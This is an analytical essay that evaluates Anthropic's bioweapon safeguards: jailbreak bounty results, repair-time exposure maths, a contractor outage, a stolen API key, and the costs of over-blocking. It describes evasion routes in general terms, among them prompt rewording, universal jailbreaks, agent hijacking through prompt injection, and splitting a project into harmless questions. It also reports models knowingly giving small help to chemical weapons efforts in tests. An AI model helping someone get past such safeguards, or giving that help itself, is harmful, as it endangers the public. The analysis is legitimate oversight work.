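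The first bounty provides less direct evidence. Sharma and colleagues gave a sample of participants' prompts to a model with no safeguards, and only about 16% produced an answer with half the usual detail. They think participants had changed their questions so much to get past the safeguards that they were no longer asking for quite the same thing. If so, many attackers lost useful answers through their own rewording, before any safeguard blocked them.

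The only test on people is Anthropic's 24-person planning trial, in which users of a jailbroken model did no better than the internet-only group, even with an extra day. With eight people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only an effect of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, which would mean the average user of the jailbroken model outscored at least about 93% of the internet-only group.

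The gap between the jailbreak group and the unrestricted group was visible even in such a small trial, so this jailbreak clearly made the model much less useful. Anthropic has not published a similar trial of a jailbreak that degraded the model less.

By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute found that its universal jailbreaks reliably produced answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. That was a general statement about many companies' systems, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's results for its own guards. But the institute's automated attack did work against Anthropic's guards. With some additional prompting, it averaged 68% on a set of unfamiliar biology questions, which the institute scored by checking answers for specific technical details. An attacker with those answers would have had much more than fragments, though it's unclear how much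 accuracy was lost because the institute didn't give a score for the same model without guards.

Jailbreaks probably degrade the model's answers in many cases, but only slightly for some of the best ones. This degradation helps, but it is a poor safeguard to rely on because skilled attackers will keep looking for jailbreaks that preserve answer quality. A determined attacker also has a reason to keep going past the point where a bounty participant gets paid.

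### How far the results apply to deployed models

The public challenge, the best-known of these tests, is a poor guide to how robust the deployed guards are. It used chemical questions, while the guards on Opus 4 covered biology, and some questions are much harder to get answered than others. Its guards were also larger, and Anthropic had allowed them to block more harmless requests. Anthropic warned that the deployed system might be less robust for these reasons.

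The later bounties suggest that it was right to do so. The four universal jailbreaks of the two-guard design took 27 hours on average, while even the fastest winner of the public challenge needed 33. Different people attacked different systems, and the 27 hours are self-reported, so the gap may not mean much. Even so, the 50 hours it took to break the guard in the challenge are not a reliable estimate for a deployed one.

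Most of the tests also covered a chatbot answering a fixed list of questions, and Sharma and colleagues noted that this leaves open how well the guards work in other settings. Cunningham and colleagues reported that bugs in the surrounding software had created effective jailbreaks during development, even where the classifiers were working properly. Testing the guards alone would miss such failures, as would testing on a platform where the software happened to work.

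The comparison between a test and a product also goes out of date, because Anthropic repeatedly changes its safeguards, sometimes to make them stricter and sometimes to reduce the burden on scientists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85%. Blocking less doesn't necessarily make a universal jailbreak easier to find, especially since Anthropic kept its restrictions on fields such as virology and toxicology. But results from before the change can't show whether it did.

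New government tests could show how hard universal jailbreaks are to find, if Anthropic asked for them. Submitting a model is voluntary. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company released Claude Mythos 5.1 that September without submitting it, the first time it had bypassed the institute.

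## From rare jailbreaks to low risk

Even if universal jailbreaks are hard to find, a model isn't necessarily safe to release. One rare jailbreak could do a lot of damage if it kept working for months, and some attackers might not need a jailbreak at all. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic therefore made a longer argument that its protections were sufficient. It assumed that an attacker needs help over weeks or months and wants the kind of weapon that the guards are trained to recognize. From there the argument has five steps:

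1. Without the new safeguards, the likeliest source of lasting help would be a universal jailbreak that anyone could find online.
2. With the safeguards, public jailbreaks of this kind will be rare.
3. If one does appear, Anthropic will notice it.
4. Anthropic will then repair the weakness quickly.
5. Every other route to lasting help is unlikely.

The claim about the most likely route is easy to accept for 2025, when an attacker could choose among many models with well-known jailbreaks, but it applies to a world without the safeguards. Once public jailbreaks are rare, most of the remaining risk may come from other routes, so the argument for low risk depends more on those routes being unlikely as the safeguards improve.

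### One day in five to ten

Anthropic forecast that a highly effective public jailbreak would generally be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and that the answers it produced would probably be somewhat worse than an unrestricted model's. If such jailbreaks were available far more often, Anthropic thought it would very likely notice and could then consider more burdensome defenses.

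This allowance is surprisingly generous. A 90-day project would include nine days of access at one day in ten, and 18 at one day in five. An attacker with three dozen questions could ask them all in nine days at a rate of four a day. Safeguards that met the forecast would therefore mainly limit when an attacker could ask questions, rather than how many. How much that matters depends on how the days of access are spread out and which questions can wait.

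Suppose the open days are scattered, so that a jailbreak has an independent 10% chance of working on any given day. An attacker who gets stuck will wait nine days on average for help. If that happens a dozen times, the waits add 108 days, and a three-month project takes more than six. Some work can't pause for nine days, and a longer project gives the authorities more time to discover it. But a patient attacker might accept the delay.

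Attackers can also save up their questions, or ask in advance what to do if a step fails. This helps with problems they can foresee, but not with the unexpected results that make novices need continuing help. Still, AI agents make a single day with a working jailbreak more useful to an attacker than it was in 2025.

Now suppose the same exposure comes as one stretch of about 36 days a year. Only about a third of 90-day projects started at random times would overlap with it, whereas nearly every project would include at least one scattered day. But the projects that overlapped with the long stretch could get weeks of continuous help. The forecast gives the same number for both patterns. The single stretch is worse if sustained help is what makes a novice dangerous, as Anthropic believes, but scattered days are worse if one good answer can get someone past the hardest step.

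Real attackers wouldn't start at random times either. Somebody who had been putting off a project could begin on the day a jailbreak appeared. For these reasons, keeping jailbreaks unavailable 90% of the time doesn't necessarily reduce the risk by 90%.

### Why repair time matters as much as discovery

Availability depends on how often people publish new jailbreaks and on how long each one keeps working. Suppose a new one appears 60 days after each repair. If a repair takes 10 days, a jailbreak is available for 10 days in every 70, or 14% of the time. If it takes 30 days, a jailbreak is available for 30 days in every 90, or 33% of the time. The table shows this share for other combinations.

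| Time from one repair to the next jailbreak | 3-day repair | 10-day repair | 30-day repair | 90-day repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 5% | 14% | 33% | 60% |
| 180 days | 2% | 5% | 14% | 33% |
| 365 days | 1% | 3% | 8% | 20% |

Repair time here runs from when a jailbreak becomes public until it stops working, so it includes the time Anthropic takes to notice. Exposure depends only on the ratio of repair time to the time people need to find the next jailbreak, so halving the first reduces exposure as much as doubling the second. With 60 days between jailbreaks, Anthropic would have to notice and repair each one in less than a week to limit exposure to one day in ten.

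Anthropic expected to be about that fast in many cases. In 2025 it wrote that it could often fix a weakness within 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers, but that fixing a fundamental flaw exposed by an attack might take weeks to months. Under the 60-day assumption, a one-day repair would leave the system exposed less than 2% of the time, and a three-month repair most of the time. The average therefore depends heavily on how many jailbreaks need slow repairs. At least one did, since government testers had found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards.

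The evidence for fast repairs came from a test on about 16,000 prompts from the first bounty. Anthropic split the prompts by date, had language models write variations on the earlier attacks, and trained a guard on the results. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new guard took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but Anthropic warned that deploying a guard could take days.

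This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy. The later prompts came from the same bounty as the earlier ones, so the same people probably wrote many of them while refining the same ideas, and nobody was adapting to the retrained guard. The remaining 0.53% could also come from many techniques that each work occasionally or from one universal jailbreak that works every time, since either could produce the same low average. Anthropic acknowledged that some attacks would probably get around this kind of retraining entirely.

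Anthropic also expected its repairs to have a cumulative effect. Training a classifier guard against one kind of jailbreak can help it stop kinds it has never seen, so each repair might also delay the next jailbreak. But few models had such guards in early 2025, and Anthropic expected attackers to get better at defeating them with practice. It said it remained to be seen how the two effects would balance.

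### The record up to February 2026

Anthropic's forecast would have allowed for 27 to 54 days of exposure to public jailbreaks in the nine months to February 2026, but the known total was zero.

However, nine months is a short time to judge how often a rare event happens. If public jailbreaks appeared at random about once every three months, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in nine months. At that rate, if each one took 30 days to fix, the model would be exposed a quarter of the time. The record makes such a high rate unlikely, but it is far from showing that the rate is zero.

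Repairs went worse, with Anthropic fixing the jailbreaks it learned of privately more slowly than it had hoped. It did not say how long the fixes took, and it left the estimate of 1 to 10 days out of its new description of rapid response, which lists only the considerations that affect how it responds. One of these is whether a jailbreak is public, so Anthropic might well fix a public one faster than a private one. Even so, exposure had been low up to that point because nobody had published a jailbreak, and fast repair had hardly been necessary. A leak by a bounty participant during a slow repair would have been a much harder test of the argument.

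Anthropic had also weakened one of its ways of noticing jailbreaks. In offline monitoring, classifiers examine conversations afterward, so they can be slower and more powerful without keeping users waiting. In its October 2024 plan for ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic made offline monitoring one of four main layers of defense, and in May 2025 it described monitoring as a way to spot jailbreaks in real use and measure how often people found them. By February 2026 it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because the results weren't actionable enough to make it a priority.

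That left the bounty, other red-teaming and the contractors who watch forums and black markets. These are good ways to learn about a jailbreak that someone reports, publishes or sells. A person who finds a jailbreak and uses it quietly may leave no trace except in their own conversations, which are what offline monitoring examines. So the change casts more doubt on whether Anthropic would notice a private jailbreak than on whether it would notice a public one.

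Anthropic may have been right that the alerts weren't very useful, since nearly all of them would have been false alarms. But it seems to have moved partway back toward examining past conversations. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report from a security perspective, describes a move toward keeping data from the most capable models for 30 days, so that Anthropic can find sequences of requests that look harmless individually. It had already caught several people using stolen accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, but only by looking across many requests. Many of the weapons projects Anthropic has in mind would take longer than 30 days, so investigators would usually see only part of one.

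### The other routes

Anthropic calls the possible routes to sustained help "threat variants". It listed seven in May 2025 and eight in February 2026.

| Route | Anthropic's view in May 2025 | What changed by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A public universal jailbreak | The likeliest route, but the safeguards would make it rare | Anthropic knew of none since May 2025 |
| 2. A private universal jailbreak that the attacker finds | Unlikely, because the attacker would have to find it well before everyone else who was looking | "Plausible", but testers find few, and repairs may also close ones that nobody has reported |
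| 3. A private universal jailbreak that the attacker gets from someone else | Unlikely, because the seller would have to reach this attacker without Anthropic learning of the jailbreak | Much the same |
| 4. A trusted user's exemption from the guards | Unlikely, because of vetting, monitoring and security rules | Unlikely, "though not implausible", with more exemptions to come |
| 5. Theft of the model's weights | Very challenging for the "vast majority" of attackers | Very challenging for the "majority" |
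| 6. A stolen copy that someone else makes widely available | Unlikely, because theft is hard and Anthropic would try to shut the copy down | Much the same |
| 7. Redacted | Not on the list | A new route that Anthropic does not describe publicly |
| 8. Questions about seemingly harmless topics (number 7 in 2025) | Unlikely, because the guards should block such attempts | Unlikely, because the guards should make such attempts less effective |

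Most of the wording changes are small, but nearly all express less confidence. Readers of the list could also make the common mistake of assuming that because each route is unlikely to be open, the chance that any of them is open must also be small. If six independent routes each had a 5% chance of being open to a particular attacker, the chance that at least one was open would be about 26%. Anthropic gives no probabilities for its routes, so readers can't do this calculation with real figures.

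The routes aren't really independent, either. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects people to have more reason to steal model weights as it closes off other ways to access a model's abilities. Its security measures are meant to stop criminal groups, political hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the best-equipped state attackers. The typical novice couldn't steal the weights that way, but could benefit if one of those insiders or state attackers made a stolen copy public.

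Anthropic's reasoning about private jailbreaks changed the most. In 2025 it argued that an attacker would have to beat all the bounty participants, red-teamers and hobbyists by a wide margin. That argument works only if the others eventually find the same jailbreak. If there are many jailbreaks, Anthropic could keep fixing those found through the bounty without ever fixing the one an attacker was using. In February it added that many known jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one may also fix others. This is a better argument, but its strength depends on how much the weaknesses overlap.

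The overlap may be limited. Mowshowitz concluded from the August 2026 report that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels are, and he doubted that even the institute was close to the limit of what is possible. If one team keeps finding jailbreaks that the bounty misses, a skilled attacker might too. A novice probably couldn't, which is the main reason this route seems unlikely. The institute's apparent advantage also makes the release of Mythos 5.1 without its testing look more concerning. Anthropic plans to improve its own red-teaming until it finds more jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined.

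By August Anthropic had also considered whether an attacker could hijack somebody else's AI agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, so that the agent follows them. If the agent belonged to a customer with an exemption, the attacker might use it to get help without being subject to the safeguards. Anthropic considered meaningful help by this route extremely unlikely. According to the account of the argument on ai.rud.is, people already have a strong financial incentive to hijack agents for free computing, which should be easier, and there is no sign that anyone has done so on a significant scale. That is decent evidence against a large and reliable supply of hijacked agents, but weaker evidence about a single attacker, who would need only one or two.

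### Eleven months without the guards

The largest known failure was the eleven-month gap on the contractor platforms, where about 50,000 people could use Claude without the guards. It doesn't fit any of the routes Anthropic has described publicly. The closest is the misuse of an exemption, but Anthropic had never decided to exempt these people.

The cause was a traffic setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the guards would have flagged. The Next Web reports that the only way to find such exchanges later was to go back to the raw transcripts. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model, not just rate a fixed set of answers. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have gotten a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

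Anthropic's regular tests might have caught such a problem if they had covered the contractor platforms. In February 2026, Anthropic described sending identical prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google cloud platforms to check that the guards blocked the same content on each, but it did not list the contractor platforms.

Anthropic also considered outages in its forecast. It wrote in a footnote that a period when the guards were down and the model answered harmful questions would be similar to one with an available universal jailbreak, "although worse". It expected such events to be rare. Anthropic repeated this footnote in February 2026, when the guards had been off on the contractor platforms for about nine months.

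The forecast was about jailbreaks that anyone could look up, while only contractors had this access, so the gap doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. But the safeguards were off for those 50,000 people every day for about 330 days, long enough for a project lasting several months. The gap also undermines the claim that Anthropic would notice a serious failure and respond quickly.

### What the review of the transcripts found

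After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, which used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read all 62 of the remaining transcripts and a random 30 from the red-teaming exercises. None of these 92 showed clearly concerning misuse, though a handful might have been relevant to either legitimate research or weapons work.

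This is fairly reassuring about ordinary contractors. Very few people want to build a biological weapon, and a model that read everything found only 62 suspicious transcripts without an obvious explanation. (It could have missed well-disguised requests, of course.)

The review is less reassuring about red-teamers, the group Anthropic thought an attacker could have joined. Staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, or about 8%. If one attacker had produced ten of the 378, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten more than 40% of the time. Red-teamers are also expected to ask dangerous questions, so a reader might not have recognized a real attack in the sample. There is no evidence that this happened, but staff could have been more certain with little extra work by reading the other 348.

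Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. As ai.rud.is notes, this relies on the premise that an attacker needs repeated help over weeks. Even if that is true, short conversations don't fully rule out such help, since a person can spread a long project over many of them. Knowing whether any one contractor kept returning to the same worrying topics would be more informative.

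### A stolen key

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip of a second failure involving contractors. A few people at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a company's models. They used it to access models they had no permission to use for their work. Access remained possible for several weeks, and for about two of them this included access to Mythos Preview without the biological guards. The contractors did not get the model's weights or any customer data.

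Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. That is about as fast as a repair can be, but the exposure lasted for weeks because nobody at Anthropic had noticed it. In the earlier calculation, an instant repair after three unnoticed weeks counts as a three-week repair. Anthropic had foreseen in 2025 that an attacker might steal an API key from a trusted customer, and it paid contractors to watch for leaked keys. But this key came from a vendor, and Anthropic learned of it from an outsider's tip.

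Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the contractors probably weren't working on biological weapons. He would worry far more that they were collecting the model's answers to train a copy. But because the classifiers were missing in this case, he would think there was a good chance that anyone who claimed to have gotten past them had gone around them and never needed a jailbreak. This is a serious objection to relying on the bounty results, because bounty participants attack the classifiers directly and can't discover that the classifiers are switched off somewhere else.

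### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, while the contractor gap was still open, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It gave the same rating to the risk its models add to that from other companies' models and to the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. It also concluded that it met the standard it recommends for the whole industry.

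In August Anthropic corrected the February rating to "low". It had not found an attack, or even a clear attempt at one. But it now knew that the guards had been missing from a large part of its operations, and it thought this made other undiscovered gaps more likely. Mowshowitz considers those possible gaps the right thing to worry about. He reports Anthropic's current rating as low but not negligible, which he finds reasonable for now. (Anthropic also raised its rating for the risk that its models themselves behave dangerously from "very low" to "low", but it did so because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.)

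It is hard to know how large this change is without probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without safeguards would add a 1% chance per year of an attack as deadly as COVID-19, which caused an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths. That would be about 100,000 expected deaths a year. Safeguards that removed 90% of the risk would leave 10,000, which few people would call low. If the model added only a 0.001% chance, the same safeguards would reduce expected deaths from 100 a year to 10.

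The evidence about jailbreaks can therefore show, at best, how much the safeguards reduce the risk. The remaining risk also depends on how dangerous the model would be without them. Estimating it would require knowing how many people would try to build a weapon, how many of them would give up when the model refused, and how much its help would improve the chances of the rest. Anthropic wrote in February that early analysis suggests AI could materially increase the likelihood of attacks, and it cited a paper from the research organization GovAI on converting capability evaluations into risk assessments. But it stressed that the methods remain very uncertain, and it did not use them to quantify its own rating.

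The most intuitive reason to believe the risk is low is that terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons, and have caused few casualties with them compared with a pandemic. This reason has little to do with the safeguards. Mowshowitz expects nobody to carry out such an attack until well after AI has made it possible for some of the people who want to, because there are so few of them and they face so many obstacles. If he is right, several years without an attack would be likely whether or not the safeguards worked, so it wouldn't be much evidence that they did.

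It is hard to tell from the outcome whether the rating is right, so somebody has to check the reasoning. In April 2026 Anthropic authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. The Trust had not requested one for the August report. Mowshowitz thinks it should at least request one next time. A reviewer with the full text could examine the repair times and the redacted route, neither of which the public can judge.

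## Harms the scope leaves less protected

Someone could get dangerous help from Claude without a universal jailbreak, a stolen model or an exemption. Anthropic may never have trained the guards to block what the person wants, as with chemical weapons in May 2025. The guards may be trained on the topic but still miss the request. Or each answer may be harmless by itself and dangerous only when combined with the others. These gaps have different remedies. Training the guards on more topics fixes a gap in coverage, and making them stricter reduces misses, but neither does much to stop someone from combining harmless answers.

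Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it offered less protection against CBRN weapons outside its main focus and against threats that need only a little guidance. It thought these threats were less likely. It also argued that the ASL-3 standard, as it read it, didn't require strong assurance against them, though this argument concerns what Anthropic had promised rather than how dangerous the gaps are.

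### Public facts and other topics

The scope leaves out single facts that are commonly available, and this omission is the easiest to defend. A model that repeats the first result of an internet search adds almost nothing to what an attacker could do, and blocking such facts would mostly hinder legitimate users such as chemistry students.

A fact can be public and still be hard to find. The model saves a novice little time on a fact they could look up in five minutes, but it might save weeks if the fact is in one of several hundred technical papers and the novice wouldn't recognize its importance. The experts who examined Mythos Preview reported savings of about that size. Anthropic's reason for giving public information less protection is therefore strong for the formula of a nerve agent, but weak for information that was safe only because it was hard to find. Anthropic's phrase "commonly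 available" seems to allow for this distinction.

Hacking was a larger omission. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests. Fable 5 launched with such safeguards that June. Even so, the August 2026 risk report has no separate chapter on cyberattacks, according to ai.rud.is. Mowshowitz finds this odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone aren't catastrophic enough, but thinks that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with them.

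### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

When Opus 4 launched, Anthropic said it was considering extending the guards to some other CBRN threats. It had put a prototype guard against chemical weapons online three months earlier, so a lack of know-how can't be why it left them out.

Anthropic explained its priorities more fully in February 2026. It puts biological agents that could cause a pandemic first, because the damage could be so large that even rare attempts would matter. A lack of knowledge and skill is also among the main obstacles to making such weapons, so AI could substantially help an attacker. Defenses are hard to build, and there might be no early warning. Chemical weapons come second. AI can help with them too, but Anthropic thinks an attacker would need many smaller attacks to do catastrophic damage, which would give the authorities a chance to intervene. It puts radiological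 and nuclear weapons last because the main obstacle is getting the materials, although it is working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

The case for putting pandemics first is strong. A pandemic that killed 10 million people would do as much harm as 10,000 chemical attacks that killed 1,000 people each. Pandemics would therefore deserve priority even if they were thousands of times less likely. Mowshowitz agrees with the ranking and regards even a biological attack that doesn't spread by itself as a much smaller threat than a pandemic.

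Ranking some threats lower doesn't justify leaving them uncovered, however. Being able to intervene after a first chemical attack doesn't help the victims of that attack. Chemical weapons are also much easier to set aside under Anthropic's later description of catastrophe than under its earlier one. In 2023 its examples included thousands of deaths, which one very bad chemical attack might cause. In February 2026 it described catastrophic risks as the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems.

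The argument about materials is stronger for nuclear weapons than for radiological ones, because governments guard nuclear material closely, while hospitals and factories routinely use radioactive sources. But a radiological attack would probably kill far fewer people than a pandemic or a nuclear explosion, so ranking it near the bottom still seems reasonable.

Anthropic has since extended the safeguards to chemical weapons. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a help page for a later model, describes filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the standard safeguards on all recent frontier models as covering chemical and biological use, so it is unclear how far they cover radiological and nuclear weapons. Outsiders have tested the chemical safeguards mainly in the public challenge of February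 2025, when a few skilled people got past a prototype after days of work. A year later, Anthropic described its continuing bounty as using only biological questions.

The extension was needed, because expert red-teamers who examined Mythos 5 without safeguards rated its help with chemical weapons at or near specialist level, higher than the median rating for biology. In a separate trial, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. The model's help was mostly moderate, and the resulting plans were plausible on paper but depended on untested physics and on scaling up, which the model couldn't solve. It also made arithmetic errors and lost track of constraints in long sessions. Chemical weapons may still be the smaller danger overall, but we can no longer explain that by saying AI helps less with them.

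### Models without classifier guards

Anthropic also leaves its weaker models without classifier guards. In February 2026 these models, which were under ASL-2, included Sonnet 4, Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5, a fast, cheap model that was then one of its main commercial products. They do have refusal training, a usage policy, filters on the data that customers use to retrain them, and ways to report problems. Anthropic argues that the models add little catastrophic risk because they wouldn't help an attacker much "even if fully accessible".

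In principle this is a better argument than the one for the stronger models, because it holds even if every safeguard fails. But it depends on where Anthropic draws the line, and some of the weaker models were close to it. The table gives the best scores Anthropic reported. In the virology tasks, a model works through parts of acquiring a virus, with five attempts allowed.

| Test | Best model under ASL-2 | Best model under ASL-3 | Comparison |
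|---|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1 | 0.76 (Haiku 4.5) | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) | ASL-3 threshold: 0.8 |
| Virology task 2 | 0.635 (Sonnet 4) | 0.912 (Opus 4.6) | ASL-3 threshold: 0.8 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 39.7% (Sonnet 3.7) | 48.3% (Opus 4.6) | Human experts: 22.1% |

Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 on one task, just below the 0.8 threshold, and Sonnet 3.7 easily outscored human experts on difficult virology questions. Neither result means that a novice could use these models to make a weapon. But Haiku 4.5's shortfall was small compared with the difference between having safeguards and having none.

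The safeguards may also have changed which model is most useful to a novice. In Anthropic's planning trials, people with an unrestricted Sonnet 4 outscored those with only the internet, while people with a jailbroken version of a safeguarded model did no better than the internet-only group. Jailbreaks for models without these safeguards are easy to find, so an attacker might get something like the benefit of an unrestricted Sonnet 4. The comparison is uncertain because the two trials differed in several ways and a jailbreak might degrade Sonnet 4 too. Still, once the strongest models are well protected, the weaker ones may account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

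Some people do misuse the weaker models. Anthropic's September threat intelligence report (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse. The people involved used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. This doesn't show that anyone used Haiku for biology, and Fable 5 had been public for only part of that period. Anthropic makes a similar judgment about a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. In that model's system card, it considers the help limited for people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but is less certain about people who already have expertise.

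### Harmful answers the guards miss

The safeguards sometimes fail on topics they cover. Anthropic accepts this because it assumes a novice needs weeks of help, but that is less reassuring if an attacker can make the safeguards fail at will on the one question that matters.

That may be easier than the bounties suggested. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that by October 2026 the company had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the people in its bounties. Across 24 combinations of eight biological questions and three generations of guards, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human participants had weeks to months.

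Outsiders can't tell from the comparison how complete any of the answers were, and Anthropic knows far more about its own safeguards than an attacker would. But the comparison does mean that the best human result on a question was well short of what was possible. The system should also help Anthropic find and fix what its safeguards miss before other people find it, so whether it makes the safeguards safer on balance depends partly on how soon attackers have something similar.

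Refusal training also fails sometimes. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) covers tests in which Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 operated a computer and, in some settings, knowingly gave small amounts of support to efforts to develop chemical weapons. This is weak evidence about the guards, because it concerns the models' own willingness to help. But a second layer of defense matters more when refusal training is unreliable, and the models under ASL-2 have only refusal training.

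### Harmless answers that add up

A better guard could recognize the exchanges that current guards miss, but there may be nothing to recognize in any one exchange if someone divides a project into questions that students and doctors ask every day. Anthropic considers this route unlikely because it designed the guards to limit it, but neither its 2025 report nor its February 2026 report explains how the guards do so.

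The safeguards check each exchange in the context of its conversation and block a broad band of material around the prohibited topics, which probably helps with questions that are only slightly disguised. But a filter can block an ordinary question only by blocking it for everyone who asks. Anthropic therefore can't add much more of this protection without also adding to the burden on biologists.

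Looking across conversations could avoid some of that tradeoff. Suppose that for every attacker who asks a certain question, 10,000 innocent people ask it too, which is far too many to justify blocking it. If one in a hundred of those people also asks a second question the attacker needs, and one in a hundred of that group asks a third, only one innocent person has asked all three. Someone who has asked all three is then as likely as not to be the attacker. Real innocent users' questions overlap more than this, because everyone taking the same course asks similar things, and an attacker could use several accounts or several companies' models. Even so, the pattern of questions contains information that no single exchange does.

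Anthropic has done little of this for biology, as far as is publicly known, and by February 2026 it had made offline monitoring a lower priority. Since June 2026, its 30-day retention rule has covered all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, including traffic on other companies' platforms and from business customers who want nothing kept. The rule doesn't cover less capable models, which could answer many harmless-looking questions just as well.

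Storing conversations is useful only if somebody examines them. Anthropic accepts in its roadmap that stopping sophisticated misuse takes "more than blocking individual AI outputs", and it aims for fully automated investigations by January 1, 2027. The first ones will look for cyberattacks on some of its products. Human investigators already look for biological misuse, as the threat intelligence report shows, but they can't follow every user.

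Novices' lack of skill is a better reason than the design of the safeguards to think this route is unlikely for them. The route requires knowing which innocent questions to ask, noticing when an answer is wrong, and fitting the pieces together. This reason is weaker now than it was in 2025, because another AI model can do some of the planning, and it is much weaker for trained scientists.

### What wider blocking costs

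Anthropic tried blocking a much wider range of requests when it launched Fable 5. It wrote that it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow selection of bioweapons requests was enough, partly because models had become better at real scientific work. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

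Most of the people affected by the original filter were not weapons researchers. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed it so that Fable 5 could answer more questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and give doctors and nurses more help with clinical work. In its tests, Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could safely answer about 85% of the biology requests the model had been passing on. Anthropic defended the original filter by saying that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months.

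A filter is harder to narrow when the legitimate work is dangerous. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on a component of snake venom. Public-health workers preparing for an outbreak also ask about many of the same pathogens as people who might want to cause one. Fable 5 still passes on requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Vetting can help a large laboratory, but it is less practical for a teacher or a small clinic with one unusual question.

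Passing a request to a weaker model harms the user less than refusing it. A patient who asks about a blood test gets an answer from a good model instead of the best one, and may not lose much. Anthropic's argument that wide blocking would be disproportionately burdensome was stronger in 2025, when a blocked user got no answer. The argument still applies in part to companies that build medical or teaching products on Claude, because blocked requests through the main developer interface fail unless the developer has arranged a fallback.

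This makes a middle position more attractive than it was when Opus 4 launched. Anthropic can reasonably be overcautious about advanced virology on its strongest model if the weaker one handles most questions well. The same reasoning gives little support to blocking questions about ordinary medicine and school biology, because that would hurt many more people and the answers are in textbooks.

### Which tools to compare with

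Whether a model adds to the danger depends on what an attacker would otherwise use. Anthropic's 2025 baseline compares models with the tools available in 2023. This usefully rules out excuses based on competitors' models, but an attacker today would not realistically be limited to 2023 tools.

A hypothetical example shows how the choice of baseline matters. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2023, 3% with a rival company's unguarded model, and 4% with an unguarded Claude. If the attacker picks the best tool available and safeguards work perfectly, the chances of success are as follows.

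| Which models have guards | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4% |
| Only the rival's | 4% |
| Only Claude | 3% |
| Both | 1% |

Judged against today's tools, safeguards on Claude prevent one percentage point of risk and safeguards on the rival's model prevent none. Each company would have little reason to add them, although together they could remove three points. The 2023 baseline avoids this problem by making each company responsible for the whole danger its model would pose. Other developers did add protections. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

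Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't enforce a classifier guard on other people's computers or recall the model once they have copies. If the rival's model in the example were open-weight, the risk could never fall below 3%, whatever Anthropic did. If an open-weight model then became as useful to the attacker as Claude, the guards would stop almost no one except people who didn't bother to switch. The danger would still look large against the 2023 baseline, and the guards would still block scientists' legitimate requests.

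How close the world is to that point is disputed. ai.rud.is describes GLM 5.3, a freely available model, as equal in capability to Mythos 5, but this is an opinion given in a discussion of hacking. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities they "could not find anywhere else". Both claims could be true, since models with similar general ability may differ a lot in biology. Giving GLM 5.3 and Fable 5 the same biological tasks would test this, much as Anthropic compared other models' output when it defended Fable 5 in the hacking dispute.

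Anthropic's risk reports now rate both the risk its own models add and the total risk if every developer acted as Anthropic does. Mowshowitz welcomes having both. The total is more useful for judging whether a capability is dangerous enough for the whole industry to guard, while the added risk is more useful for deciding how many doctors and biologists one company should turn away today. Judged by added risk, the case for guards on an aging model like Opus 4 gets weaker with each good open-weight release, but the case for guarding the strongest models lasts as long as they can do things the open ones can't.

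## When the attacker is an expert

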